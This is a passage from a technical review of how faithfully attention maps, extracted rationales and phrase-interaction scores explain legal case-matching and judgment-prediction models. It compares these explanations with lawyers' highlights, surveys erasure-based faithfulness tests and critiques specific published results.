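The debate has not been settled. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the answer, and found that training can produce accurate models whose attention does not pick out that part. Methods that push most attention weights towards zero reduced this problem. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), considered the dispute unlikely to be resolved soon.

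More recent evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares several kinds of heat map using two tests. The first checks whether the map is high where the model itself points when asked to locate an object. Even at its best layer, attention scored 0.38, while a random map scores about 0.5. The second checks whether deleting the map's darkest region changes a correct answer. On questions about text in images, deleting attention's region changed 19% of answers, compared with 53% for the paper's own map and 8% for a random region. On a second set of questions, deleting attention's region changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for a random region.

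Attention sinks are part of the problem. These are parts of the input that receive a lot of attention although the answer doesn't need them. Softmax weights must sum to one even if nothing in the input is relevant, so some of the weight has to go where it does little harm to the output. In a case-matching grid, a model could easily learn to assign this weight to one stock sentence in the second case whenever a sentence in the first has no counterpart. The stock sentence's column would then be dark in many heat maps without indicating a match between the cases.

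The conflict between tests in the methamphetamine example can also arise with other numbers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every part of the input a number. It uses those numbers to predict how the output will change when the input does, and averages the squared errors of the predictions.

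Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves open which comparisons count, and that people have to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice in which an American lender must give its principal reasons for refusing credit. In case matching, a judge may want to know whether the match would disappear without a certain pair of sentences, which is a question about comprehensiveness. A clerk who plans to read only the highlighted sentences needs them to be sufficient.

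Good predictions cannot replace these tests. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal English, to predict which human rights articles applicants had invoked. They explained its outputs with SHAP, which gives each word a share of the prediction. Adding a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes did not change classification performance but worsened sufficiency in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A faithfulness result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if both are equally accurate.

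Legal papers have long offered attention heat maps without such checks. *Automatic Judgment Prediction via Legal Reading Comprehension* (Long, Tu and colleagues, 2018) presents heat maps for divorce cases as evidence of interpretability, and a footnote says that all the examples come from correct predictions. *Sequential Multi-task Learning with Task Dependency for Appeal Judgment Prediction* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2022) bases its "interpretability analysis" on heat maps for three appeals. Its model uses attention to link the facts to the grounds of appeal, but removing both the attention and the grounds lowered accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.5% and the F1 score from 73.7% to 72.5%.

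### Removing the rationales in IOT-Match

Yu and colleagues did test faithfulness. They gave IOT-Match's classifier different parts of the text, with and without the explanations that the model generates, and measured how often it predicted the right label:

| Sentences in the input | ELAM | ELAM, with explanations | eCAIL | eCAIL, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.83% | 73.65% | 71.33% | 71.33% |
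| Extracted rationales only | 70.35% | 73.87% | 72.67% | 82.00% |
| All except the rationales | 65.01% | 69.98% | 72.40% | 79.20% |
| None | – | 71.27% | – | 68.47% |

They write that accuracy "drops dramatically" without the rationales, and conclude that the rationales are faithful. The columns without explanations hardly support this. Compared with using the full text, removing the rationales lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on ELAM but raises it by 1.1 points on eCAIL. On eCAIL, the text without rationales gives only two fewer correct predictions out of 750 test pairs than the rationales alone.

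The ELAM figure is more surprising, given how little text is left. Experts marked about three quarters of ELAM's sentences as rationales. If the model extracts a similar share, removing the rationales leaves about four sentences per case, which are supposed to be irrelevant.

The classifier is very unlikely to be guessing the most common label when it has so little information, because its F1 score in this condition is 63.35%. The published scores appear to be averages over the three labels, because recall differs from accuracy. A program that always gives the same answer can't score more than 33% on such an average.

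So a lot of the predictive signal lies outside the extracted rationales. Some of it may come from rationales that the model failed to extract, and some from other sentences that mention the same events or from the stock phrases of a particular kind of case. In eCAIL, the labels depend only on tags attached to about 12 sentences per case. Even a perfect extraction would leave more than 100 sentences, which probably repeat much of what the tagged ones contain.

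The rows also probably do not describe one model. The row that uses all sentences and no explanations has the same results as the paper reports for Sentence-BERT, a separate baseline that encodes both cases with BERT and predicts the label with a small network. All eight figures (accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on both datasets) agree to the second decimal. Most likely, Yu and colleagues used the baseline's results for this row and trained another classifier for each of the other inputs.

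Retraining the model after deleting sentences changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a model gets the drug from sentence 1 of the methamphetamine case and doesn't use sentence 3. If we delete sentence 1 and keep the model fixed, the prediction fails, which shows that the model relied on that sentence. If we delete sentence 1 and train a new model, the new model can learn to use sentence 3 and may score just as well. This shows that the text contains the same information elsewhere, but not what the first model used. The ELAM result is still useful because it suggests that the rationales contain information that adds about four points of accuracy and that a new classifier can't recover from the other sentences.

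The explanations make the comparison even harder to interpret. IOT-Match generates them from the rationales, so adding them to the "all except the rationales" input restores much of the rationales' content. On eCAIL, adding them to that input raises accuracy from 72.40% to 79.20%. On ELAM, the explanations perform better on their own than the rationales do.

One cell of the table is probably wrong. In the all-sentences row for eCAIL, adding explanations leaves all four scores unchanged, although it adds between 5 and 10 points in the two rows below. Yu and colleagues attribute the low score to noise from irrelevant sentences. A copying error would explain it better, so the gap between 71.33% and 82.00% is weak evidence until somebody repeats the run.

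Even a flawless version of this experiment would show only which sentences matter. The heat map also presents particular sentences in the two cases as corresponding, but IOT-Match discards those pairings before it classifies.

### Changing the cells of a fixed model

To test an interaction matrix, one has to change the matrix. Replacing all of it, as Xu and colleagues did, can show that its content helps on average. Testing a single heat map means adapting the procedure of Serrano and Smith to individual cells:

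1. Train the model once and freeze every parameter. Run it on a pair of cases and record the matrix and the probabilities of the three labels.
2. Choose a cell, such as the darkest one. Set its attention weight to zero in both directions, along the row and down the column, and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again.
3. Run the later layers with the altered weights and everything else unchanged, and record the new probabilities.
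4. Repeat this with control cells of similar weight. Erasing a large weight disturbs the model more than erasing a small one, wherever it is.
5. Erase the darkest cells together, and then do the reverse and keep only those.

Suppose a model gives "match" a probability of 0.80 for the two computer-crime cases discussed earlier. Erasing either the cell that links the two findings of guilt or a typical control cell lowers this to 0.78. Erasing the cell that links the two confessions lowers it to 0.45. The experts aligned both the guilt sentences and the confession sentences, and both cells are dark, so the heat map is equally plausible for both. But the prediction depends on the confessions, which could appear in almost any criminal case.

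The test would take about a minute and a half on one graphics processor, far less time than experts need to align 500 pairs. A 15-by-15 grid has 225 cells, so erasing each of them once for all 500 ELAM test pairs takes 112,500 runs, and Xu and colleagues report a speed of 77 milliseconds for 100 candidates.

If erasing a cell doesn't change the prediction, the cell may still matter. Two cells may carry the same information, so that erasing either one alone does nothing, which is why the fifth step erases cells in groups. The model of Xu and colleagues also has two matrices, semantic and legal, and one can compensate for a change in the other. The model also attaches each sentence's own vector to the mixture from the other case, so much information reaches the classifier without passing through either matrix. Giving every cell in both matrices the same weight would show how much the matrices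 contribute to a particular prediction. If the probabilities hardly change, the pattern of dark and light cells had little effect on the label.

Erasing a weight in the legal matrix is likely to have a small effect in any case. As calculated earlier, a perfect match among 15 sentences gets a weight of only 0.16 when the other cosines are 0. Erasing it therefore redirects about a sixth of the mixture, even if the cell looks very dark in a heat map of the cosines.

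Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the trained model would never have produced the altered weights. Replacing weights with those from other real pairs of cases, rather than with zeros, would keep the later layers' inputs closer to those they received in training. Training the model from several initializations would also help. If five versions predict the same label with five different heat maps, no single map can explain why models of this design predict that label.

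Some of the results for BERT-PLI follow from its max-pooling step. In the earlier example, two candidate paragraphs had vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7). If we add a third with (0.8, 0.6) and draw the map by summing each vector, the third cell is the darkest, with 1.4 against 1.0 and 0.9. But max-pooling gives (0.9, 0.7) with or without the third vector, so erasing the darkest cell in the row would not change the prediction.

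## Where lawyers look and where models look

Erasing cells can show which text a model depends on. To find out whether lawyers depend on the same text, researchers usually ask them to highlight the parts of a judgment that matter to them.

In a laboratory study of Chinese case retrieval, 72 people highlighted text while judging whether criminal cases were relevant to one another. Some had specialised in criminal law, some had trained in other areas of law, and some had no legal training. The study used 15 query cases with four candidates each, and participants produced 540 sets of highlights on the candidates, nine per candidate. The stolen credit card example discussed earlier comes from the same study.

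### What people gave as their reasons

Participants had to explain each judgment in terms of key circumstances and key elements. They rated key elements, which are close to what ELAM calls constitutive elements, as significantly more important than key circumstances. But the instructions had defined relevance by these two aspects, so the ratings partly reflect the instructions.

They could also cite the criminal charge, the issue in the case or the application of law. The two groups with legal training ranked these three in the same order of importance. People without legal training ranked them in reverse and cited them much less often. A criminal law expert checked the answers and found that people with legal training had usually identified the charge correctly, while the others often had not. Only the criminal law specialists could state the issue reliably. Annotators from outside the field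 may therefore be least dependable at identifying the issue, which is where their accuracy matters most for a reference standard for legal reasoning.

The researchers measured how well two people's highlights agreed with the overlap coefficient, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of words each person marked:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lvert A_1 \cap A_2 \rvert}{\min(\lvert A_1 \rvert, \lvert A_2 \rvert)}$$

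If one person marks 10 words and another marks 100 that include those 10, the overlap is 1, so highlighting a lot tends to raise the score.

On the query cases, people without legal training agreed with each other significantly less than the other two groups. On the candidate cases, all three groups were about equally consistent. The researchers suggest that people read a candidate by looking for matches with the query, which doesn't take legal training. Agreement was lower when a query involved several charges. It was also lower when a candidate was irrelevant, probably because the evidence for irrelevance is more scattered.

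People without legal training also made more mistakes in judging relevance. They sometimes made the same mistakes, and their judgments agreed with each other more than those of some legally trained participants did. High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right.

### Highlights by position and section

The first 30% of a judgment had the most highlights. The share then fell until about 80% of the way through, where it rose sharply. The researchers attribute this partly to reading habits and partly to the layout of Chinese judgments, since the late rise comes where the court usually gives its opinion. The opinion section had the highest density of highlights, and the facts also had many.

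People without legal training marked more of the first tenth of the judgments and lost interest sooner. They paid much more attention to the details of the parties and the procedural history, which may mention an unrelated earlier conviction, and marked less of the detailed story. The criminal law specialists marked more than the others between 30% and 50% of the way through, where the judgments tend to set out arguments and evidence.

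A heat map that was dark in the opening third and in the court's opinion would match many of these highlights, whatever the case was about. As with the diagonal line in ELAM's grids, comparing a model with people requires a baseline that uses position alone.

### Model weights compared with highlights

The researchers compared the highlights with word weights from TF-IDF, BM25 (a word-matching formula that adjusts for document length) and BERT. They used a BERT model pretrained on 6.63 million Chinese criminal documents and fine-tuned it on 73 LeCaRD queries that were not in the user study. BERT dates from 2018, so the results apply to an early generation of retrieval models.

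For each term in a candidate case, the researchers added the attention it received from the query to the attention it received from its own section. This gives each term a single score, so the comparison does not test the pairings in an interaction matrix.

They rescaled every set of weights to run from 0 to 1 and scored its similarity to one person's highlights with a log-likelihood, which averages this quantity over the terms:

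$$o_i \log w_i + (1 - o_i)\log(1 - w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the model's weight for term $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the person highlighted the term and 0 otherwise. Scores closer to zero mean greater similarity.

On the query cases, BERT's attention was significantly closer to people's highlights than TF-IDF's weights were. On the candidate cases, BERT was usually still closest, but by a smaller margin. BM25 was closer than TF-IDF there, and the average of the two was closer still. BERT's attention to the candidates was closer to the highlights when its prediction was correct.

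Both the word-matching methods and BERT were more similar to people without legal training than to legally trained people. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on basic features of the text, such as matching keywords. TF-IDF and BM25 do this by design, but the conclusion about BERT is an inference that the measure supports less strongly than it seems to.

The log-likelihood depends on the level of the weights as well as their order. Suppose a lawyer highlights 20 of 100 words. A model that gives those words a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.6 has ranked them perfectly, but scores −0.75. A model that gives every word 0.2 has no idea which words matter, and scores −0.50. (This leaves aside the two words that rescaling sets to exactly 0 and 1.)

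The measure also gives higher scores to people who highlight less. If a model gives every word a weight of 0.1, its score is −0.33 against someone who marks 10% of the words and −0.54 against someone who marks 20%. The people without legal training marked less of the facts, and the groups' similarity to the models differed mostly in the facts. Some of that difference may therefore come from how much people marked rather than what they marked. A measure based only on how the words rank would be a better check.

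### Training BERT on lawyers' highlights

The researchers also tried to make BERT's attention more like a lawyer's. They first trained the attention to match the share of legally trained participants who had highlighted each term, using 12 queries and 48 candidates. Then they trained the model to predict relevance in the usual way.

Retrieval improved for models that used the facts or the court's opinion, with a larger gain for the facts. Results for the decision section were less encouraging, which the researchers attributed to overfitting because few people had highlighted anything there. Retrieval improved on both the study's own cases and LeCaRD cases without highlights. The study's own cases were an easier test because the model had already trained on highlights from most of them. The LeCaRD result is better evidence, although it rests on 18 queries that the researchers also used to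 decide when to stop training.

Human attention thus seems useful for retrieval. It could help without making the model do any more legal reasoning, for example by focusing a comparison of wording on the most relevant sentences. Repeating the first stage with highlights from people without legal training would have shown whether legal training mattered.

### Senior lawyers and search queries

In *Boosting legal case retrieval by query content selection with large language models* (Zhou, Huang and Wu, 2023), two lawyers with more than 20 years' experience marked the important text in LeCaRD's queries. The lawyers saw the criminal charge and concentrated on facts about the offender, the interest the law protects, the conduct and the state of mind. On average, they marked 19% of a query.

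Zhou and colleagues ranked the words of each query by their weight in BM25 and by their attention in BERT. Words the lawyers had marked tended to rank higher in both, but the agreement was weak. Only 26% of the words in BM25's top tenth were in the marked text, compared with about 19% expected by chance. BM25 gave high weights to words that were frequent in the query and rare in other documents, while BERT's attention did the opposite.

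They then used the marked text as the query and compared it with keywords, key sentences and summaries that GPT-3.5 extracted or wrote. The table gives the percentage of the top five results that were relevant. BERT-CLS is a simple BERT model that processes the query and the candidate together.

| Query | BM25 | BERT-CLS | BERT-PLI | Lawyers' text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6 | 46.2 | 43.4 | All |
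| Keywords | 43.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 34% |
| Key sentences | 42.6 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 52% |
| Summary | 42.2 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 44% |
| Lawyers' marked text | 44.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 | All |

The lawyers' selection did best with all three models. Some of the gain probably comes from shortening the queries, since they average about 500 characters and this version of BERT-PLI takes only the first 200. But BM25 has no such limit and also improved by four points, so the lawyers picked out useful text.

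Covering more of the text the lawyers marked did not reliably improve retrieval. The key sentences included more of it than the keywords did, but every model retrieved fewer relevant cases with them. The key sentences were more than three times as long, so they diluted the lawyers' choices with other material. The summaries covered less than half of the marked text, yet both BERT models did nearly as well with them as with the lawyers' selections, so a selection can differ a good deal from an expert's and still work well for retrieval.

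### Experts reject a classifier's rationales

In a more recent comparison, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT to classify European Court of Human Rights cases by whether the Court found a violation. The model classifies one case at a time instead of matching cases, so there is no interaction matrix to check, but the study is unusual in testing both faithfulness and expert opinion on the same model.

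The classifier had an F1 score of 0.77. Namazov and colleagues extracted rationales from it in two ways:

- **MaRC** searches for a mask that hides as much of the text as possible while preserving the prediction. The hidden text should not support the prediction by itself, and the visible words should form connected passages.
- **ISR** scores the words by several methods, including attention weights, gradients and random numbers. For each case it keeps the selection that changes the model's output most when masked.

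They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness on scales where higher is better for both, and also ran the classifier on the extracts alone and on the text without them:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, extracts only | F1, extracts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention scaled by its gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
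| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC did best on the first two measures, where plain attention was no better than random scores. But the classifier predicted outcomes almost as well from the high-attention text alone as from the full text, and much less well from MaRC's extracts. The first two measures use the model's confidence and the last two use only its final labels, so they can disagree. The methods also select different amounts of text. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of text and retrained the classifier, attention did best and ISR beat MaRC. However, retraining tests what a new model can recover, which is the problem described for IOT-Match.

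Removing randomly chosen passages lowered the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.54, on a balanced test set where guessing would give about 0.50. Removing ISR's passages lowered it to 0.52, so most of the drop probably comes from damaging the text rather than from the choice of passages.

In the expert test, a lawyer (Expert A) marked the facts that supported a violation in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on the right to private and family life. Expert A knew which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation. Expert B then judged the extracts from Expert A, MaRC and ISR without seeing the rest of the case. For each set, Expert B decided whether the extracts together supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one.

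ISR's extracts failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's did in seven. Expert A's extracts were far more sufficient, although they contained fewer words than MaRC's. In an earlier round with five other cases, experts judged the extracts one at a time and found that only 13 of 159 from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported the outcome.

### Wrong facts or broken sentences

Many of the extracts were unreadable. From a case about an eviction in Moscow, ISR produced 25 fragments such as "family . 12 . on 15", which Expert B dismissed as "random words". Nobody could infer a violation from these fragments, but Expert B's objection is as much to how the text was cut as to which facts the model used.

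In a case about a father who wanted his children returned from Hungary to Spain, Expert A marked whole sentences about the parents' relationship, the mother's move to Hungary, the father's application and the courts' decisions. MaRC's extracts include clipped pieces of all of these. Expert B would see broken text, but a sentence-level comparison, like the one used for case-matching grids, would count the same pieces as agreement with Expert A. Showing Expert B the full sentence around each fragment would help to distinguish poorly selected passages from poorly clipped ones.

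Lawyers rate explanations in fluent prose much more highly. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts gave an average score of 3.91 out of 4 to GPT-4's explanations of which Indian statutes applied. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated explanations of predicted Indian appeal judgments for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked to the outcome. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.63 and 0.70, well above the 0.24 for the human rights lawyers who highlighted words in *From Dissonance to Insights*. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but lawyers probably agree more easily on whether an argument reads well than on which words decide a case. Neither kind of rating shows what determined the model's prediction.

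### Language models as judges

Expert review of just ten cases cost Namazov and colleagues thousands of euros, so they asked three language models to make the same judgments as Expert B. Llama 3.1 did best on sufficiency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. On support it scored 0.29, with an interval that included zero. On sufficiency and support respectively, Gemma 2 scored −0.03 and −0.23, which is no better than chance, and Mixtral scored 0.22 and 0.03.

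Giving the models examples of Expert B's judgments raised Gemma's scores but lowered Llama's. When the examples came with polished explanations, Gemma and Mixtral's agreement with each other on sufficiency was 0.87, but their agreement with Expert B was only about 0.2. The untrained readers in the Chinese study also agreed with each other but differed from expert judgment.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models were not yet reliable enough for this job. The three they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little about current models from the figures. A better model would also be hard to recognise with only 30 sets of extracts and one expert as the reference.

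### What a difference from lawyers can prove

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues also compared their two lawyers' highlights with the words that a gradient-based measure ranked as most important to six outcome classifiers. The mean kappa between model and lawyer was between 0.09 and 0.12. That is low, but it is fairer to compare it with the kappa of 0.24 between the two lawyers than with perfect agreement.

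Giving the models the text of the human rights articles raised one of their F1 scores by almost nine points but barely changed their agreement with the lawyers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models might be right for the wrong reasons, but the models might also be right for reasons the lawyers did not mark. If a lawyer marks a fact in the court's reasoning and a model relies on the same fact in the findings, a comparison of words shows complete disagreement.

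People also skip evidence. They highlight less in the middle of a judgment, where a laboratory report might give the weight of the drugs. A model that relied on that weight could be using the fact that determines the minimum sentence, but it would score lower when compared with their highlights.

Lawyers cannot highlight a reason that depends on something missing from the text. For example, a trade secret claim may fail because the judgment mentions no security measures. Highlights also record the reasons people report when asked, and people who already know the outcome may look for text that justifies it. Expert A knew that there had been a violation, and the lawyers in Zhou and colleagues' study knew the charge.

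Xu and colleagues also report that their lawyers' highlights agreed more when the two lawyers predicted different outcomes, and suggest that the lawyers picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, their description of how they coded the predictions implies that the highlights agreed more when the lawyers predicted the same outcome, so the finding is doubtful.

If a model focuses on different text than lawyers do, that is a reason to investigate it. The difference becomes serious when a faithfulness test shows that the model depends on something legally irrelevant, such as the name of the court.

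Asking annotators narrower questions could produce a better human standard than asking them to highlight whatever seems important. Zhang and Ashley had a person check whether short passages expressed specific trade secret factors, and the person agreed with the computer-generated labels on 217 of 220. Those passages were written to express a factor clearly, so real judgments would be harder to label. But an annotator who is asked "Does this sentence show that the plaintiff protected its secret?" at least knows which legal point is at issue, which the human rights lawyers often did not.

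## Tests that separate legal reasoning from fact overlap

Narrow questions can help test models as well as instruct annotators. A researcher who knows every rule that decides a set of cases can write test cases in which only one rule is in doubt and count how many the model gets right. Bench-Capon tried this on neural networks in 1993. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) describes his experiment and repeats it with modern software.

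### High accuracy without the rules

The cases concern an invented welfare benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. Applicants must meet all six conditions:

- They are at least 60 if female, or at least 65 if male.
- They paid at least four of their last five contributions.
- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the United Kingdom.
- They have less than £3,000 in capital.
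- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained his networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly.

That score was easy to reach because an ineligible applicant failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network that ignored one condition could usually be right by using the others. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of the cases. In a harder test, where every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. Bench-Capon then isolated single conditions and found that the networks had not learned the rules on age and distance.

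Steging and colleagues got much the same result. These are their averages for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | One failed condition | Age rule only | Distance rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, one failed condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

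The networks in the first row did worse on the age test than refusing every applicant, which would score 57.5%. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases helped only a little. Training on cases chosen so that each condition sometimes decided the outcome helped far more, yet scores on the ordinary test barely differ across the three rows.

Steging and colleagues also tested real law, the Dutch rules on when somebody must repair damage. They reduced the rules to ten yes-or-no features and trained networks on 500 cases. Accuracy on ordinary test cases was 98 to 99%. One condition in the rules is that the harmful act can be imputed to the person who did it. A separate test of this condition had 112 cases that met it and 16 that did not. The networks scored 91 to 94% overall, but they got all 112 of the first group right, so they must have got 8 to 12 of the other 16 wrong. Steging and colleagues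 report an even higher error rate for those 16, 87.5%, which doesn't quite fit the overall scores. Either way, the networks had learned little about when an act cannot be imputed.

Case-matching datasets probably have the same weakness as the ordinary welfare cases. Two mismatched cases tend to differ in many ways, so a model can often predict the mismatch without using the legally relevant difference. LCM-LAI's three-point lead over IOT-Match on ELAM could come from better use of legal conditions or of anything else that correlates with the labels.

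### Phrases about the wrong person

Nobody has a complete list of rules for real judgments, but experts can mark which phrases ought to matter. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such marks with what affected the output of four language models. The paper first circulated in 2024 as *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*.

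For each case, two senior lawyers chose ten informative phrases. The researchers hid these phrases in every possible combination, which gives 1,024 versions of the case, and recorded a score that rises with the probability of the model's judgment. From these scores they calculated how much each combination of phrases adds beyond its parts. In the simplest form, for two phrases $a$ and $b$, this is

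$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the score when only the phrases in brackets are visible. Suppose the score for "assault" is 0 with neither phrase, 1 with only "chased", 1 with only "with an axe", and 3 with both. The joint effect is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The full method also includes "or" effects, which apply when at least one of several phrases is visible, and it allows effects of single phrases.

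The effects that Chen and colleagues call interactions have little in common with the cells of an interaction matrix. A cell compares one sentence from each of two cases, and the prediction may not depend on it. A phrase interaction measures a change in the output due to phrases from a single case, so it is closer to the erasure tests for faithfulness.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labeled the phrases relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading, typically because they describe somebody else's conduct. A joint effect counts as reliable if it involves at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An "or" effect counts in proportion to its relevant phrases.

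In one case, Andy and Bob argued with Charlie. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing slight injuries, and Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment for Andy. But only 41.5% of the total size of the phrases' effects on the model's score was reliable. The other 58.5% came from irrelevant phrases, such as "morning", or from what Bob did. The phrase "slightly injured" raised the score by 0.47 and "bit" by 0.33, while Bob's shovel raised it by 0.93 and the death he caused lowered it by 1.04. BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, also reached the right judgment, with 44.5% of its effects reliable.

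A share of 41.5% is hardly better than chance. The experts marked four of the ten phrases as relevant, two as irrelevant and four as forbidden. If the effects were assigned to single phrases at random, 40% would be reliable, compared with 31% for random pairs combined by "and". The share therefore depends heavily on how many of the ten phrases are about Bob. In a robbery case with no forbidden phrases, SaulLM's share was above 80%.

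The share also doesn't account for whether effects point in the same direction. The effects of the shovel and the death nearly cancel, leaving −0.11, but both count in full. Chen and colleagues' report that more than half of the effects were unreliable across their datasets therefore doesn't mean that more than half of each decision rested on bad grounds. The models also had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

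The robbery case contains a simpler and more convincing result. Two men with a knife robbed a person who was walking home from work. SaulLM output "robbery" when the victim was "a judge", but "not mentioned" when the victim was "a volunteer" or "a programmer". The victim's job is not part of the definition of robbery, and no theory of interactions is needed to see that the model was using it.

### Taking distracting cues away

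One remedy for a model that relies on an irrelevant cue is to make the cue useless and retrain the model. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that predict whether the Court found a violation.

Their first dataset accidentally contained cues that revealed the labels. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court rejected them on formal grounds, and they were labelled "no violation". Almost all of these texts opened with a stock sentence about the applicant and the applicant's lawyer, which the other texts lacked. The inadmissible cases also had lower paragraph numbers. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 score fell from about 81% to 51%. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with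 a violation could flip the prediction.

To find more cues, T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained simple decision trees on words and short phrases, and a human rights expert sorted the most predictive ones into legally relevant and distracting. They then trained the main model to predict the outcome while making it hard for additional networks to recover the distracting words, the country and the length of the text from the model's internal representation.

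An expert had marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases for the first task, and another dataset supplied marks for 50 more. If the expert marked five paragraphs in a case, the researchers took the five that most influenced the model and counted how many were the same:

| Model | Any violation | Articles alleged | Articles violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.2% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
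| Original | 29.7% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Without paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| All known cues countered | 34.5% | 44.8% | 46.0% |

Agreement improved on every task, though the standard errors are around three points and the best score is still below 50%. The original model for the first task had an F1 score of 81.2%, even though its choice of paragraphs was barely better than random. After the treatment, its F1 score was 81.5%. Two models with nearly the same F1 score can depend on noticeably different text, and nobody could detect the difference from their predictions on ordinary cases.

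The same treatment could target the cues suspected in case matching, such as stock confessions, the position of a sentence or the name of the court. But it only works on cues someone has thought of, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that their models had come to rely on subtler ones instead.

### How far word matching gets

A dataset can also be too easy to show whether a model uses law. The usual check is to run BM25, a word-matching formula that does not represent legal elements.

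*DELTA* compares BM25 with neural retrieval models on LeCaRD, without training any of them on that dataset. On average, 89% of BM25's top five results were relevant, compared with 67% for a general Chinese BERT, 81% for Lawformer, which had trained on Chinese legal documents, and 93% for DELTA. DELTA's lead over BM25 on this measure was not statistically significant, although it ordered its top ten results significantly better. Li and colleagues suggest that the Chinese system usually treats cases with similar causes as relevant, so finer distinctions matter less.

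Word matching is not always that strong. After training on Canadian cases, DELTA got 27% of its top five results right on the 2022 COLIEE data, compared with 13% for BM25. On the 2023 data, the figures were 13.2% and 12.2%. A strong BM25 score shows that a neural model has little to gain on that dataset from going beyond word matching, but not that the model itself works by matching words.

BERT-PLI is a useful example because its design included a specifically legal step, the entailment training. Its creators reported that this step raised the final F1 score by seven to nine points. Althammer and colleagues repeated the comparison with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU:

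| Version | Original F1 | Replication F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, LSTM | 49.2% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary BERT, GRU | 51.5% | 60.0% |
| Legally trained BERT, LSTM | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| Legally trained BERT, GRU | 58.6% | 49.1% |
| BM25, top five results | – | 52.3% |

In the replication, legal training lowered the score with both networks, and one legally trained version did worse than BM25. Precision ranged from 38% to 90%, so the results are too unstable to prove that legal training is harmful. But the entailment training was the main reason to expect legal content in the map's vectors, and a map without it worked at least as well.

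### Comparing issues and reasoning separately

Recent systems try to build legal distinctions into the comparison. *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (Arulanandam and de Silva, 2026) uses a language model to divide each judgment into facts, issues, decision and reasoning. It then compares each section with the same section of another judgment, using both BM25 and the cosine similarity between text vectors, and adds up the scores with learned weights.

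On a set of 312 Canadian queries, the system's first result was correct for 95 queries, compared with 82 for BM25 and 83 for a combination of BM25 and vectors that ignored the sections. This modest gain may be inflated, because the weights were chosen by the same measure on the development data. The system had at least one correct case in its top ten for 66% of queries, compared with 70% for BM25. On a larger set from COLIEE 2025, 8.4% of its top five results were correct, compared with 7.1% for BM25, 4.3% for LEGAL-BERT and 3.7% for BERT.

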